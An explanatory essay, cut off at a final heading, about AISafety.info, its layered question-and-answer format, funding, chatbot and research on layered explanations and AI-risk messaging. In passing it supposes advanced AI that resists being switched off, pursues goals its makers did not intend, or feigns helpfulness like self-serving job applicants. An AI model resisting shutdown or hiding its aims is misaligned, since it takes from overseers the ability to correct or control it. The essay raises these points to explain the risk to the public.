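# AISafety.info and layered explanations of AI risk

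## What is AISafety.info, and what problem were its layers meant to solve?

AISafety.info is a question-and-answer website about existential risk from artificial intelligence, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI safety research, started the project, and volunteers and paid editors write the answers. It was originally called Stampy, which is now the name of the site's chatbot. Visitors first see a short text, the first layer, and can reach deeper layers by clicking, hovering, following a link or asking a question. The project chose this format so that one site could work for everyone from complete newcomers and sceptics to people looking for a job in the field.

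AISafety.info covers a narrower subject than its name suggests. *What is this site about?* limits the scope to dangers on the scale of human extinction from future AI systems that can outsmart humans. These systems must also be misaligned, which means that they act in ways their designers and users did not intend. This excludes a terrorist who gets a chatbot to help design a pathogen, because the AI is doing what a human told it to do. It also excludes biased hiring software, which already exists and does real harm, but on a smaller scale. The editors say they want to inform people about the risk of extinction and do not advocate any particular policy. They aim to reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general, and to represent all the major positions where those researchers disagree, which they say is often.

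The site's neutrality is limited to what governments should do about AI risk. It takes a side on whether the risk is serious. Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info* preserves the site's front page from 20 March 2026, whose two headlines say that smarter-than-human AI may come soon and could lead to human extinction. Staying neutral on policy also gets harder once other groups use the site's text. AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a public funding application from 2023, says the team was discussing partnerships with outside groups that would use its content in social media campaigns. One of them was the Campaign for AI Safety, an advocacy organisation.

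### From a Discord bot to a website

Stampy began as a bot on Miles's server on Discord, a group chat service. It collected questions that viewers left under Miles's videos and passed them to the server's members, whose answers went into a wiki. The name refers to a thought experiment Miles popularised, in which an AI that cares only about collecting stamps ends up turning everything within reach, including people, into stamps.

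By late 2022 the volunteers had built a web interface for the answers. They also ran threads on a discussion forum inviting people to ask questions that might sound stupid, and planned to turn the results into new entries. Some early users thought serious people would find Stampy too frivolous, so the team built a plainer version at a different address and then moved to aisafety.info.

AISafety.info soft-launched in autumn 2023 with 280 answers live and hundreds more in draft. The team announced it only on two forums where people already discuss AI risk, and first asked readers to point out factual or logical errors in the answers. The team planned to delay a full launch through Miles's YouTube channel until it was confident in the content.

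The collection seems to have grown slowly after that. When AISafety.info published a new series of introductory articles, it advertised "300+ other articles" on the site. LessWrong's list *AI Alignment Intro Materials* dates two of the site's introductory posts to April and May 2025. If the round figure is roughly right, the site gained a few dozen answers in a year and a half, and the editors spent at least part of their effort rewriting the introduction. The site was still running in 2026. In March, its front page carried a survey to help the team set its strategy, and the partner site AISafety.com, in *Volunteer projects*, listed it as active and in need of volunteers to suggest edits.

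### One link for everybody

The case for layers is that readers differ widely in what they already know and believe. One has never heard the argument that AI could be dangerous. Another has heard it but thinks people could simply switch the machine off. A third already accepts it and wants to know which research groups exist and what they work on. The first reader could barely follow a text written for the third, who would waste time on one that starts from zero.

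The usual tool for an audience like this is a list of frequently asked questions. When the project recruited its first paid writers in early 2023, it argued that such lists tend to be either "too long so you can't find your question" or too short to answer it. Adding questions makes the list more likely to include a given reader's question, but also makes that question harder to find. Adding a paragraph to an answer helps the readers who need it, but pushes everything below it further down the page for everyone else. On an ordinary page, where all the text is visible at once, an editor can only compromise between too long and too short.

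AI safety already had plenty of resources written for different readers, but somebody had to match each reader with the right one. A person who wants to send something to a doubtful colleague needs to know what the colleague's objection is and which of many videos, essays and papers answers it. The team thought this kind of knowledge was scarce, and that its scarcity made it harder to bring people into the field. It therefore planned a "single point of access" that anyone could share with anyone, where readers would choose what to read because they know best what they want to ask. Questions that expand on the page, a search box and a way to request missing answers would replace the guidance of a well-informed friend. The team expected this to save people time and bring more of them into the field well prepared, which would speed up safety work. It also argued in the AISafety.info application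 that better public understanding of AI risk improves the odds of a good outcome under quite different assumptions about how events unfold.

Interface designers call the underlying principle progressive disclosure, which means showing the essentials first and the rest on request. The idea is older than the web. Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext" in the 1960s, also proposed "stretchtext", a document that expands in place when the reader wants more detail and shrinks again when the reader wants less. In 1996 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave designers of visual displays a rule that many still repeat: overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand. In most software the hidden layer holds options, and someone who prints a letter without opening the advanced settings loses nothing. But when the text is an argument, the hidden part may contain a premise, and a reader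 who doesn't open it is left with a conclusion and no reason to believe it.

Folding text away eases the trade-off between length and completeness but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to decide what a stranger must read before clicking on anything. At the soft launch, the project ran into the FAQ problem again in its section for newcomers, the one part of the site where readers have not yet had a chance to ask for more. The section opened by saying that AI systems had grown "increasingly capable" and might soon reach superhuman skill in many areas. A reader with no background in AI asked what kind of systems these were and what they were capable of. The same reader thought a real newcomer would give up at the next step, to human extinction. The editor who replied accepted the criticism and said that an introduction has to either leave gaps in its reasoning, run too long, or cover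 too little to count as an overview. The editor leaned towards adding a bit more text and some links.

### Who writes the answers

A site built this way needs a lot of writing, since every branch a reader might open needs its own text. The project calls this work distillation, which means rewriting research or scattered arguments as a shorter and clearer explanation. At first, unpaid volunteers did it. In early 2023 the project announced its first Distillation Fellowship, which offered up to five people $2,500 a month each for three months of full-time editing. Applicants had until 6 March to write or improve answers and comment on each other's drafts. The organisers judged them on both, partly by counting the stamps of approval that participants gave to helpful feedback.

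A second fellowship ran from 3 July to 2 October 2023 at the same rate. This time the organisers picked fellows mainly through a three-day write-a-thon in June, which they held with Apart Research, a group that runs AI safety hackathons. The prizes were $1,000, $600, $300 and $100 for the four best entries, and $200 for one serious entry drawn at random.

Every answer is stored in a Google Doc, which any reader can open through an edit button on the site to comment or suggest changes. For the June event, AISafety.info asked for answers of a few paragraphs with links to outside resources. Each article had one main author, who had the final say during the event, while other participants commented and proposed edits. To publish an answer, a writer normally asks for feedback on Discord and then, once confident in the draft, asks a reviewer to check it. Writers could use a language model to produce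 a first draft if they marked it as such and took responsibility for anything the model made up. The organisers told people not to do this if they didn't know the subject well enough to catch such errors.

This process seems better suited to catching unclear writing than expert-level mistakes. Most of the people commenting on a draft are other writers, and while Miles was to act as quality control manager and Steven Kaas led the fellows, neither could be a specialist in everything the site covers. The team knew this, and its 2023 application promised more contact with experts. At the soft launch, it asked specialists to join a call and go through the answers on their own area. Expert review matters because the site is meant to represent what researchers think, including where they disagree, and a writer new to a subject may not know where the disagreements are.

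### Money, and how the project could fail

The AISafety.info application lists about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, a small funder that had approached the project, and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk. Both sums paid for writing fellowships. A third funder, Lightspeed Grants, had offered $75,000 for another fellowship but had not accepted a larger request to pay for software developers. This left the interface, which was meant to make the text work for all readers, dependent on what programmers could do in their free time.

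Later grants are harder to add up. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $47,000 from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn for the project's general support, with a second figure of $60,000 in brackets. The two amounts may overlap, because Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) labels figures of this kind "Speculation". The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (2024) includes $99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, a partner organisation. That money covered a little more than one full-time salary for work on infrastructure across about fifteen projects, one of which is AISafety.info.

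The project was still short of money. In an undated appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, the AISafety.info team wrote that "Stampy is about to die". It had cut its monthly spending from about $12,000 to $6,000 and was down to a skeleton crew. It asked for $40,000 to cover three to four months, which implies spending at about the old rate. By May 2026 the appeal had raised $395. The team said that, whether or not it raised the money, it would finish a video with Miles and improve its chatbot enough to satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation. Writing more articles was last on its list of uses for additional money.

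Well before this, the team had written in its 2023 application that the project might never get enough traction to justify its cost, for instance if the quality never became high enough for a full launch. It also wrote that the site might reach people and lead them to make worse decisions. This could happen if the views common among AI safety researchers turned out to be wrong or badly conceptualised. It could also happen if readers took away only part of the message, believing that AI will be enormously powerful but not that alignment, getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, is hard. The team did not spell out which decisions it had in mind, but the obvious one is trying to build powerful AI first.

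Layers make that second failure more likely, because the reader chooses where to stop. In Longterm Wiki's copy of the front page, someone skimming the headings of the four main arguments reads that AI is advancing fast, that it may pursue goals, that it can win a conflict against us, and that experts are highly concerned. Two of these headings are about how powerful AI is or will be, and none is about the difficulty of alignment. Alignment research appears further down, under "Advanced sections". The page warns of extinction at the very top, so skimming it won't reassure anyone, and the articles behind the headings have room to explain why good intentions might not be enough. But a reader who stops at the headings has seen no reason why a sufficiently careful company couldn't build AI safely.

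## How do the layers work, and how have they changed?

An editor can keep an answer short by folding extra detail, which hides it within the answer until the reader clicks, or by branching, which moves it to a separate question with its own answer. AISafety.info relies mostly on branching. Someone who opens "What is compute?" can normally expect a few paragraphs with links and no hidden, fuller version.

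AISafety.info once let writers fold an answer by dividing it in two with a "See more" marker. The marker still appears in an undated test document where the site's developers try out every format that writers can use, with a note that it "should now do nothing at all". They give no reason for dropping it. The tools that remained for adding detail inside an answer are smaller: footnotes, and definitions that pop up when the reader hovers over a technical term. Unless a writer supplies a special text, the pop-up shows the first paragraph of the site's answer about that term. The opening of "What is an agent?" may therefore also be the definition that readers see in many other answers.

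Branches come from a list of related questions that the writer puts at the end of each document. In a May 2023 comment thread, a reader wanted the AISafety.info (2023) answer on polysemantic neurons, units in a neural network that respond to several unrelated things, to explain how they differ from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. One of the project's writers replied that the team cuts each answer down to the essentials because readers' backgrounds vary so much. The writer wasn't sure there was a major difference, but offered to write a new answer on that question if someone could point to good sources. On an ordinary page, the editor would probably have added a paragraph. Branching kept the original answer short, but the reader had to wait for someone to write the new one.

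### A page that kept growing

In 2023, the whole site worked as one expanding page. It started with a few example questions. When a reader clicked on one, its answer opened underneath and related questions appeared, which the reader could open in turn. AISafety.info described the effect as a "tab explosion in one page". According to StampyAI's *Stampy UI*, the documentation for the site's public code, the web address recorded which questions were open, closed or merely related. A reader could therefore share a link that opened the page with particular answers already showing.

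Readers with their own question could use the search box. It ran a semantic search, which uses a language model to compare meanings, so it could find an answer even if the reader didn't know the jargon. If no published answer fitted, the reader could click "I'm asking something else" and see unfinished drafts. Anyone could do this, though AISafety.info recommended it to writers looking for a draft to work on. AISafety.info added the hover definitions in May 2023, along with a page for browsing answers by topic.

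Several comments on AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* were about the interface. One commenter had expected closing a question to also close the related questions opened beneath it. Instead, they stayed on the page, which became more cluttered with every click. The only ways to clear it were to delete part of the web address and reload, or to click the Stampy logo.

The same commenter couldn't tell which question had led to which. The page indented some questions slightly, but only to mark the ones the reader hadn't opened yet. This made it hard to pick an interesting subtopic and read everything under it, which a site like this ought to encourage. Some questions also seemed unrelated to the one above them. The commenter suggested colour-coding and more levels of indentation, but added that the team would learn more from user interviews and A/B tests, which compare two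 versions of a design on different groups of users, than from any single opinion.

Steven K, the editor who answered these comments, agreed that the page was confusing and said the team had been planning to change how questions expand and collapse. A question was supposed to appear only if the writer had listed it as related, the reader had asked to see more questions, or it was left over from something opened earlier. Any unconnected question that appeared for another reason was a bug. The leftovers may explain much of the confusion, because a reader who opened one question, closed it and opened another would see the related questions of both, with nothing to separate them.

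Another commenter objected that the site underlined a term with a hover definition every time it appeared, so a paragraph that mentioned AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a human) several times had several identical underlines. The commenter wanted a definition only at the first use. Steven K thought this was reasonable and promised to pass it on, but pointed out that someone might then run into an unexplained term without realising that it had been defined earlier. One definition is enough for people who read from the top, but people who skim may need it anywhere in the text.

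This second commenter also complained that the newcomers' section assumed too much background. AISafety.info's rewritten *Intro to AI safety*, online by April 2025, partly addresses this. The page opens with a sentence claiming that AI might soon become smarter than humans and that this may cause human extinction. A few paragraphs of explanation follow under the heading "Wait, really?" The commenter had asked what AI systems were capable of, and the new text lists composing human-like text, playing Go, writing code and modelling how proteins fold. It also explains the alignment problem. But the jump to extinction, where the commenter expected the section to lose newcomers, is about as abrupt as before. The text attributes the danger to advanced AI "designed unsafely or deployed recklessly" but doesn't describe how such a system would kill anyone. Readers have to follow links below the text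 or in a sidebar to find that.

The team also gave up the expanding page. By 2025 it was linking to each question at its own address, and in documentation last updated in January 2026, StampyAI lists the homepage and the question page separately and no longer mentions a code for open and closed questions. With separate pages, the browser's back button undoes a click, which should fix the clutter. But readers can no longer keep several answers open one below the other, or share a link to a chosen set of them. The old page was much closer to Nelson's stretchtext than the new site.

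### Two introductions for the public

Even with separate pages, the team still had to decide what a newcomer should read first. In 2025 it wrote two introductions for a "reasonably smart member of the general public" and asked for criticism of them in AISafety.info's *Community Feedback Request*. The team called them a short version and a longer version, but they are separate texts, and the short one doesn't expand into the longer one.

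The short version is a narrative that takes 16 minutes to read. The team wanted it to give a decent picture of the risk to someone who will only read one article on the subject. The long version is a series of 14 articles in four groups. Each article takes 3 to 5 minutes to read, or 42 to 70 minutes for the whole series. The team meant it as a first introduction for people already interested in the ideas, and wanted each article to make sense on its own so that anyone could link to it in a discussion.

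The first layer of each introduction is a summary. The narrative, AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety*, begins with five sentences: companies are racing to build smarter-than-human AI, experts think they may succeed within a decade, nobody knows how the resulting systems work, experts disagree about whether we will lose control of them, and humanity has no plan. The story then starts in 1997, when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The series opens with a page that is also called *Intro to AI safety*. It sets out the case in four steps, one for each group of articles: AI systems far smarter than us may come soon, they may end up opposed to us, the consequences could include extinction, and we need to get our act together. The editors tell readers there that the series is too short to be more than a rough overview, that it links to other answers on the site for detail, and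 that they can read the narrative instead.

This arrangement serves different readers better than a single introduction could. Someone with 15 minutes can read a complete story, and someone with a particular doubt can go straight to the article about it. But when AI changes, the team has to update two introductions and keep them consistent with each other and with the more than 300 answers underneath. The team also posted articles from the series on discussion forums, where it had to tell readers that the most up-to-date version was on the website.

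The team expected the articles to get a few thousand to tens of thousands of views, helped by a video from Miles that would link to them. It was still unsure how much detail to leave to links and footnotes, and asked readers whether the narrative needed more or fewer of each.

### Fold it, link it or put it in a footnote?

One reader responded by suggesting collapsible sections, which the team hadn't asked about. The reader argued that people won't finish an article that answers every objection to the idea of AI risk, but an article that leaves out someone's favourite objection won't persuade that person. Collapsing the answers to objections, the reader said, would make this trade-off "much less severe".

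The team agreed that it could help and asked which passages the reader would fold, whether a folded passage should work like a long footnote, and why a link to another page wouldn't be enough.

The reader had no time to go through the articles, so the discussion never got as far as an actual passage. But the general answers are a useful guide to when each device works:

| Device | Works well for | Drawback |
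|---|---|---|
| Collapsible section | Longer material, such as a reply to a common objection | Looks odd around a short passage, and many people may open it out of habit |
| Footnote | Details that only a few readers care about | Less visible, and has no title to show what it covers |
| Link to another page | A side issue that most readers won't want to pursue | Interrupts the reading |

The most important part of a folded section is its title. A sceptic who sees the title "Couldn't we just switch it off?" learns that the writers have thought of the objection, even without opening the section. A footnote number can't show this, and neither could the site's old "See more" marker, which showed that there was more text but not what it was about. The titles of related questions can show it, but they appear at the end of an answer, and the reader may have thought of the objection paragraphs earlier.

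The reader said folding works well in a BlueDot course and in essays by Holden Karnofsky. When another commenter asked about an experiment with extreme amounts of folding, the reader thought some people would love it but that it was too much for a general audience. These are the opinions of one person, who was still learning how to use collapsible sections and offered no data on which ones people open.

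### The homepage in 2026

The homepage that Longterm Wiki stored on 20 March 2026 orders these pieces by how much commitment they require. "Wait, AI will do what?" appears under the two headlines about smarter-than-human AI and extinction, and leads to the narrative. "I need more arguments" follows, with direct links to four articles from the series. After an invitation to help, visitors can ask the chatbot their own question or pick one of three suggestions, such as "What is an intelligence explosion?". The advanced sections come last: going beyond the basics, predictions about future AI, alignment research, and AI governance.

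In 2023, the starting page offered questions about AI. The first two links on the new page are things a visitor might say after reading the headlines. One suits someone who is startled and the other someone who is unconvinced, and neither requires any knowledge of the subject. A researcher who already knows the basics has to scroll past the introductory material to reach the advanced sections, which seems reasonable if most visitors are new.

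The page also displays the chatbot prominently, as the team had planned at the soft launch. A warning next to it says that Stampy can be inaccurate and that visitors should always check its sources.

### Stampy, for questions nobody has written up

Readers will always ask questions that the editors haven't answered. The chatbot handles these with retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches a set of documents before writing a reply. AISafety.info's *AI Safety Chatbot* explains how the prototype did this.

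Before anyone asks a question, software collects books, research papers and blog posts about alignment and cuts the text into chunks of a fixed size. An OpenAI model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a reader types a question, the system finds the chunks closest to it in meaning and puts them into a prompt for a language model, with instructions on how to structure the answer and cite the sources. The language model writes a summary from the chunks, with links to the documents they came from. The system also adds one-sentence hover definitions written by people.

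Readers of the prototype could choose from three levels of complexity for its answers. All three used the same chunks of retrieved text, and only the instructions to the language model changed. A newcomer who picked the easiest level got a simplified account of whatever the search had found, which could be a technical paper, because the search didn't look for simpler sources.

The main risk is that the language model makes something up. The team first relied on citations, which let readers check an answer against its source. It was also adjusting the prompts and removing weaker documents from the collection. These measures don't guarantee a correct answer. A fixed-size chunk can end halfway through an argument, so the model may summarise an objection without the reply that follows it. Citations only help readers who open them, and the people who most need a simple answer are the least able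 to judge a research paper.

A later change probably helped more. The prototype always generated its first answer and then suggested follow-up questions that people had written, with a darker background to tell the two apart. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, Stampy now looks for a human-written answer on the site first and generates text only when nothing matches. This confines invented answers to questions the editors haven't covered, but those tend to be unusual questions, where the sources are likely to be thinner and a reader is less likely to notice a mistake.

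### One sceptic's path through the site

Suppose a visitor to the 2026 homepage thinks the whole worry about AI rests on a confusion, because a computer program doesn't want anything. They can click "AI may pursue goals", one of the four titles under "I need more arguments", to go straight to the claim they doubt. That is quicker than reading the narrative for up to 16 minutes in the hope that it addresses their objection.

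AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* is the fifth article in the series. The version stored in April 2025 starts from the assumption, "as argued previously", that superintelligent systems will exist within a few decades. Our visitor came straight from the homepage and hasn't seen that argument. This doesn't matter much to someone who only doubts the claim about goals, but someone who also doubts the claim about superintelligence has to go back to the earlier argument, so the article stands on its own less well than the team intended.

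The editors then distinguish tools from agents. A tool answers questions or fills in the details of a task that a human directs. An agent acts on its own and has goals, in the sense that it seeks out some kinds of futures over others and adapts its actions to bring them about. This definition doesn't mention desires or feelings, so it already answers part of the objection. The editors give five reasons why AI won't remain only a tool:

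- It is easy to turn a good planning tool into an agent. Someone only has to tell it to keep coming up with actions that make a goal more likely, and to carry them out.
- Once a system plans much better than people do, human supervision slows it down and makes it less profitable.
- Agents may be able to do things that tools can't, such as carrying out hard new research programmes.
- Companies are already building agents. The examples are OpenAI's Operator, which clicks and types in a web browser, and a similar feature of Anthropic's Claude.
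- Even if most AI systems stay tools, some people will build agents for reasons of their own.

The first reason is the most effective against this sceptic, because the goal comes from a person and the program only has to act on it. The fourth shows that people do build such systems. But the sceptic can accept all five and reply that an AI would then pursue only the goals we give it, which sounds safe. The editors leave that reply for later in the series, so a visitor who reads only this page has given up one objection but still has little reason to be afraid. They end by saying that it would be good if the goals of AI systems matched ours, and that it isn't clear we will succeed in making them match.

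For more detail, the visitor can hover over the word "agent", which is in the site's glossary and should bring up a definition. If the real doubt is about consciousness, the visitor can read the answer titled "Is this about AI systems becoming malevolent or conscious and turning on us?" or go back to the homepage and click the chatbot's suggested question "Are AIs conscious?". The project's writers published an answer to that second question in May 2023, so Stampy should show their text instead of generating its own.

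Suppose the visitor asks a narrower question, such as whether a chatbot that only predicts the next word can keep a goal from one conversation to the next. If no editor has written about this, Stampy searches its collection, summarises the passages it finds and links to them. The summary may be good, but it may also combine a passage about game-playing agents with one about chatbots and draw a conclusion that neither supports. The visitor would have to open both sources to find out. The collection consists of AI safety literature, most of it presumably by people who take the risk seriously, so it may not include the strongest case for the visitor's own view.

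## Do readers open the deeper layers, and do they learn from them?

The project's published traffic figures measure how many people visited the site, but not what they read there. In 2023 a commenter on the AISafety.info funding application asked about visitor numbers, time spent on the site and the kinds of people who used it. Steven Kaas replied that the site had had 15,000 unique visitors in the past 30 days, but warned that this was a poor guide to the longer term. The team had done little to publicize the site, and the figure didn't include visitors from the soft launch. Elsewhere that year the team reported about 20,000 visitors a month across its web addresses.

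A unique visitor is roughly one browser. Someone who reads on a phone and a laptop usually counts twice, and someone who leaves after five seconds counts as much as someone who reads ten answers. Page views are more informative now that each question has its own address, because they show which answers people open. They don't show who hovered over a definition or read a footnote, or whether anyone understood what they read. A survey like the one on the 2026 homepage can collect readers' opinions of what was useful, but readers can find a text easy and still misunderstand it.

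In its 2023 application, the team planned A/B tests to find out how to make information easier to take in and share. A test of the layers could give half of a group of newcomers an answer with links and the other half the same material on one page. Both halves would then answer a question that only the linked material covers, such as why an AI with a harmless goal might resist being switched off. Researchers have run similar experiments on privacy policies.

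### Privacy policies in two layers

A layered privacy notice puts a one-screen overview with standard headings in front of the full legal text. Microsoft, IBM and other large companies had adopted the format by 2005, and privacy regulators in Europe encouraged it. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the format helped people find out what a company does with their data.

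They recruited 749 internet users and showed each of them one policy, with the company's name changed to "Acme". Some people got the ordinary full text, some got a layered notice with the full text one click away, and the rest got a Privacy Finder report, which describes a company's practices in standardised phrases. Everyone answered the same four questions with the policy in front of them. Each question had three answers to choose from, so guessing would give about 33% correct.

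Only three of the six companies in the experiment had a layered notice, so the fairest comparison is between two versions of the same company's policy. The table gives the percentage of people who answered correctly, first with the full text and then with the layered notice.

| Question | Microsoft | IBM | O'Reilly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? | 96 / 86 | 86 / 69 | 100 / 80 |
| Is there a link for leaving the email marketing list? | 33 / 18 | 29 / 19 | 93 / 92 |
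| Can the company share your email address with marketers? | 49 / 52 | 67 / 56 | 50 / 62 |
| Can it use your phone number for telemarketing? | 41 / 16 | 42 / 33 | 26 / 34 |

Almost a third of people got the cookie question wrong, even though anyone can scan a page for the word "cookie". IBM's short layer mentioned only that visitors could turn cookies off in their browser, so people had to open the full policy to find a direct statement that the site used cookies.

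Readers' answers to the question about the marketing list depended heavily on what the writer put in the short layer. O'Reilly's overview included the instructions for leaving the list, and 92% of readers answered correctly. Microsoft's overview also had a link, but it was labelled "Web form" and didn't say what the form was for, and only 18% answered correctly.

Layers hurt on some questions, but the format made no significant difference to the answers about sharing email addresses. On telemarketing, McDonald and colleagues report 28% correct for layered notices and 39% for full texts, but the 39% includes the three companies that had no layered version. For the companies that had both, the full-text figure is about 35%. Whether the formats differed significantly on this question also depended on whether "the policy does not say" counted as a correct answer.

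People with layered notices worked faster, spending an average of 5.7 minutes on the telemarketing question, against 8.2 minutes for people with the full text. They also rated their policy higher for being easier to understand than most (4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 4.4), and they were about as confident as everyone else that they understood it. If the researchers had asked people only how they liked the formats, layers would have looked like an improvement.

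McDonald and colleagues inferred from the wrong answers that few people went past the short layer. They had also found in earlier tests that people rarely expanded the hidden text in Privacy Finder reports, which normally show only the most important points at first. For this experiment, they therefore put all of the report's text on one page. In that form it did best on the telemarketing question, with 61% correct. The content probably explains much of that result, because Privacy Finder makes companies state whether they telemarket and the other formats don't.

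The researchers concluded that unless a writer can identify every topic readers care about and fit them all on one page, a layered notice "effectively hides information". They still saw promise in standard formats, which people might use better once they know where to look.

### When stopping early does no harm

Linn Brandt and colleagues randomly assigned practising physicians to see a clinical recommendation in either a layered or a conventional format. Most of the physicians preferred the layered format, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they understood the recommendation.

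A clinical guideline also suits the format unusually well, because a doctor who trusts the guideline can follow the recommendation in the first layer without opening the evidence. AISafety.info can't rely on that kind of trust, so a sceptic needs to see the argument too.

KnowledgeOwl's *Create expanding/collapsing sections in an article*, a help page from a company that sells software for reference sites, advises against hiding content that would answer readers' questions, citing the usability consultancy Nielsen Norman Group. It adds that most people would rather scroll than click, except on phones, and that collapsing works well for a detailed example that only some readers need. This advice is second-hand and comes without data, but it fits the privacy results. The company also warns that readers can't open a collapsed section in a PDF, so its customers have to turn collapsing off before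 they export a page. Anyone who wants to print an explanation of AI risk could run into the same problem.

### How far this applies to an AI risk site

Participants in the privacy experiment had a specific question to answer and a chance to win a $75 gift certificate, and many still seem to have stopped at the short layer. Visitors to AISafety.info get no prize and can leave at any time, so many of them probably never get past the first layer either.

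Some differences favour AISafety.info. The second layer of a privacy notice is a legal document (Microsoft's ran to 3,725 words), while a click on AISafety.info usually leads to a few readable paragraphs. Its visitors also choose their own questions, and someone who has been wondering why we couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI has more reason to click than someone a researcher has asked about telemarketing. The percentages from the experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how many people open a second answer on AISafety.info.

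The kind of mistake people made is more likely to carry over. Readers who didn't find something in the short layer often seem to have answered as if it wasn't there at all. A sceptic who doesn't find their objection in a short explanation may do the same, so the titles of links and folded sections probably matter as much here as the label "Web form" did in Microsoft's notice.

The privacy experiment also tested only whether people could find facts. Someone can look up whether a site uses cookies without reading anything else, but to follow the case for AI risk they have to connect several claims. The telemarketing question came closest to testing this, because most of the policies scattered the relevant information and readers had to piece it together. It was also the question people found hardest, with 46% correct across all formats. So it's risky to spread one argument over several pages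 and expect newcomers to put it back together.

### Novices and experts need different texts

There is still a good reason not to show everyone the same long page. Educational psychologists have found that guidance that helps novices can hinder people who already know the subject, a pattern they call the expertise reversal effect. Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller saw it when they taught trainees in technical trades to read electrical diagrams. Beginners learned better from diagrams with written explanations, but as they gained experience, they did better with the diagrams alone.

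The usual explanation is that working memory is limited. A beginner needs the text to understand the diagram. An experienced trainee already knows what the text says, but still has to read it and match it to what they know, which uses up attention. Similarly, a paragraph explaining what an AI agent is may be essential for a newcomer but a small nuisance for a machine learning engineer.

This supports AISafety.info's view that one text can't serve everybody equally well, but it doesn't show that readers will pick the right text for themselves. In the experiments on expertise reversal, the researchers decided who saw which version. On AISafety.info readers have to decide, and newcomers are least able to because they may not know what they are missing. An engineer can quickly skip a familiar definition, but a newcomer who doesn't realise that "agent" has a technical meaning has no reason to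 hover over it. If an editor has to choose, it therefore seems safer to leave the explanations for beginners visible and collapse the technical details.

### What should the first layer say?

AISafety.info tells visitors about extinction straight away, which would probably be a mistake if its goal were to get people to campaign. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, published a preregistered randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI. The researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

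The index seems to score each harm relative to the most mobilising one, which is set at 100. Extinction risk's score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14% of people would act on it, or that reading about it had no effect. Its low ranking fits an earlier test of messages on 1,063 people, reported by Trippenbach and colleagues in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), in which existential risk did worst and jobs and children did best.

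Social Change Lab designed its research for campaigners. It says in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that most people are already concerned about AI and that the problem is turning "passive concern into active participation". AISafety.info mainly aims to help people understand a particular risk. A reader could understand the argument for extinction risk and still not sign a petition, perhaps because they can't see what a signature would change, while another could sign one about data centres without learning anything about alignment.

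The site could hardly open with the environment, since its subject is extinction. Doing so might also make the sceptics it wants to reach trust it less. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who rejects the case for extinction risk, writes in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects people who sincerely worry about extinction. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI, and he appears to have the Social Change Lab trial in mind. He also thinks the public already believes data centres harm the environment far more than they do. If he is right, the trial's most mobilising message, the environmental one, builds on a misunderstanding.

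The risk of extinction can still get a newcomer's attention. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson had 100 people in the United States each read one of four short texts about AI risk. In one text, the reader imagines being an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Afterwards, 52% of the people who read that text said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. They spent about three minutes on average on the whole survey, including the reading.

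That result is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Only about 25 people read each text, so 52% means 13 people. Wilson had no control group and didn't measure concern beforehand, relying instead on people's own reports of whether the text had changed their minds. The five possible answers were "less concerned", "no change" and three degrees of "more concerned", so someone picking at random would have chosen "moderately" or "much" more concerned 40% of the time. A fifth of the participants were also Wilson's friends and relatives, who by Wilson's account had listened to months of talk about AI risk.

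After reading a story about people gradually losing control of AI, 68% of readers were moderately or much more concerned, the highest share for any of the four texts. The lowest was 40%, for a text explaining why AI systems might pursue harmful subgoals. The differences between the texts weren't statistically significant, so we can't conclude from them that the first layer should tell a story and leave the theory for later.

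Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi provide better evidence that such texts can raise concern. In their experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes without making them less concerned about harms that AI is already causing. This is compatible with the Social Change Lab trial, because a text can worry people and still do less than other texts to make them act.

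But worry doesn't show understanding either. A commenter on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a forum post about research on vivid messages, argues that concern may be a good proxy if people have understood something true, but "it's not a good target without that constraint". Wilson's participants didn't have to explain anything they had read, so someone who came away thinking that AI will turn evil would have counted as a success.

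How people react to the word "extinction" may also be changing. Social Change Lab's researchers noticed that anger about child safety surged in the open-ended answers during the week when a scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok peaked. Six months after the trial, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described people outside the labs as increasingly hearing the warnings as a safety alarm instead of a thought experiment. It also noted that a researcher who gives a 10% chance of doom may mainly be expressing deep uncertainty, while most people would refuse to board a plane with those odds. If a first layer includes such a number, it should explain there what the number means.

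The first layer also has room to give a reason why alignment is hard, which the headings on the 2026 homepage don't do. Wilson's story of the eight-year-old who is hiring gives one quickly. Some applicants want to help, some will do whatever pleases the child, and some want the money for themselves. They can all interview well, and the child doesn't know enough to tell them apart.

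## How do other AI safety explainers handle the same trade-off?

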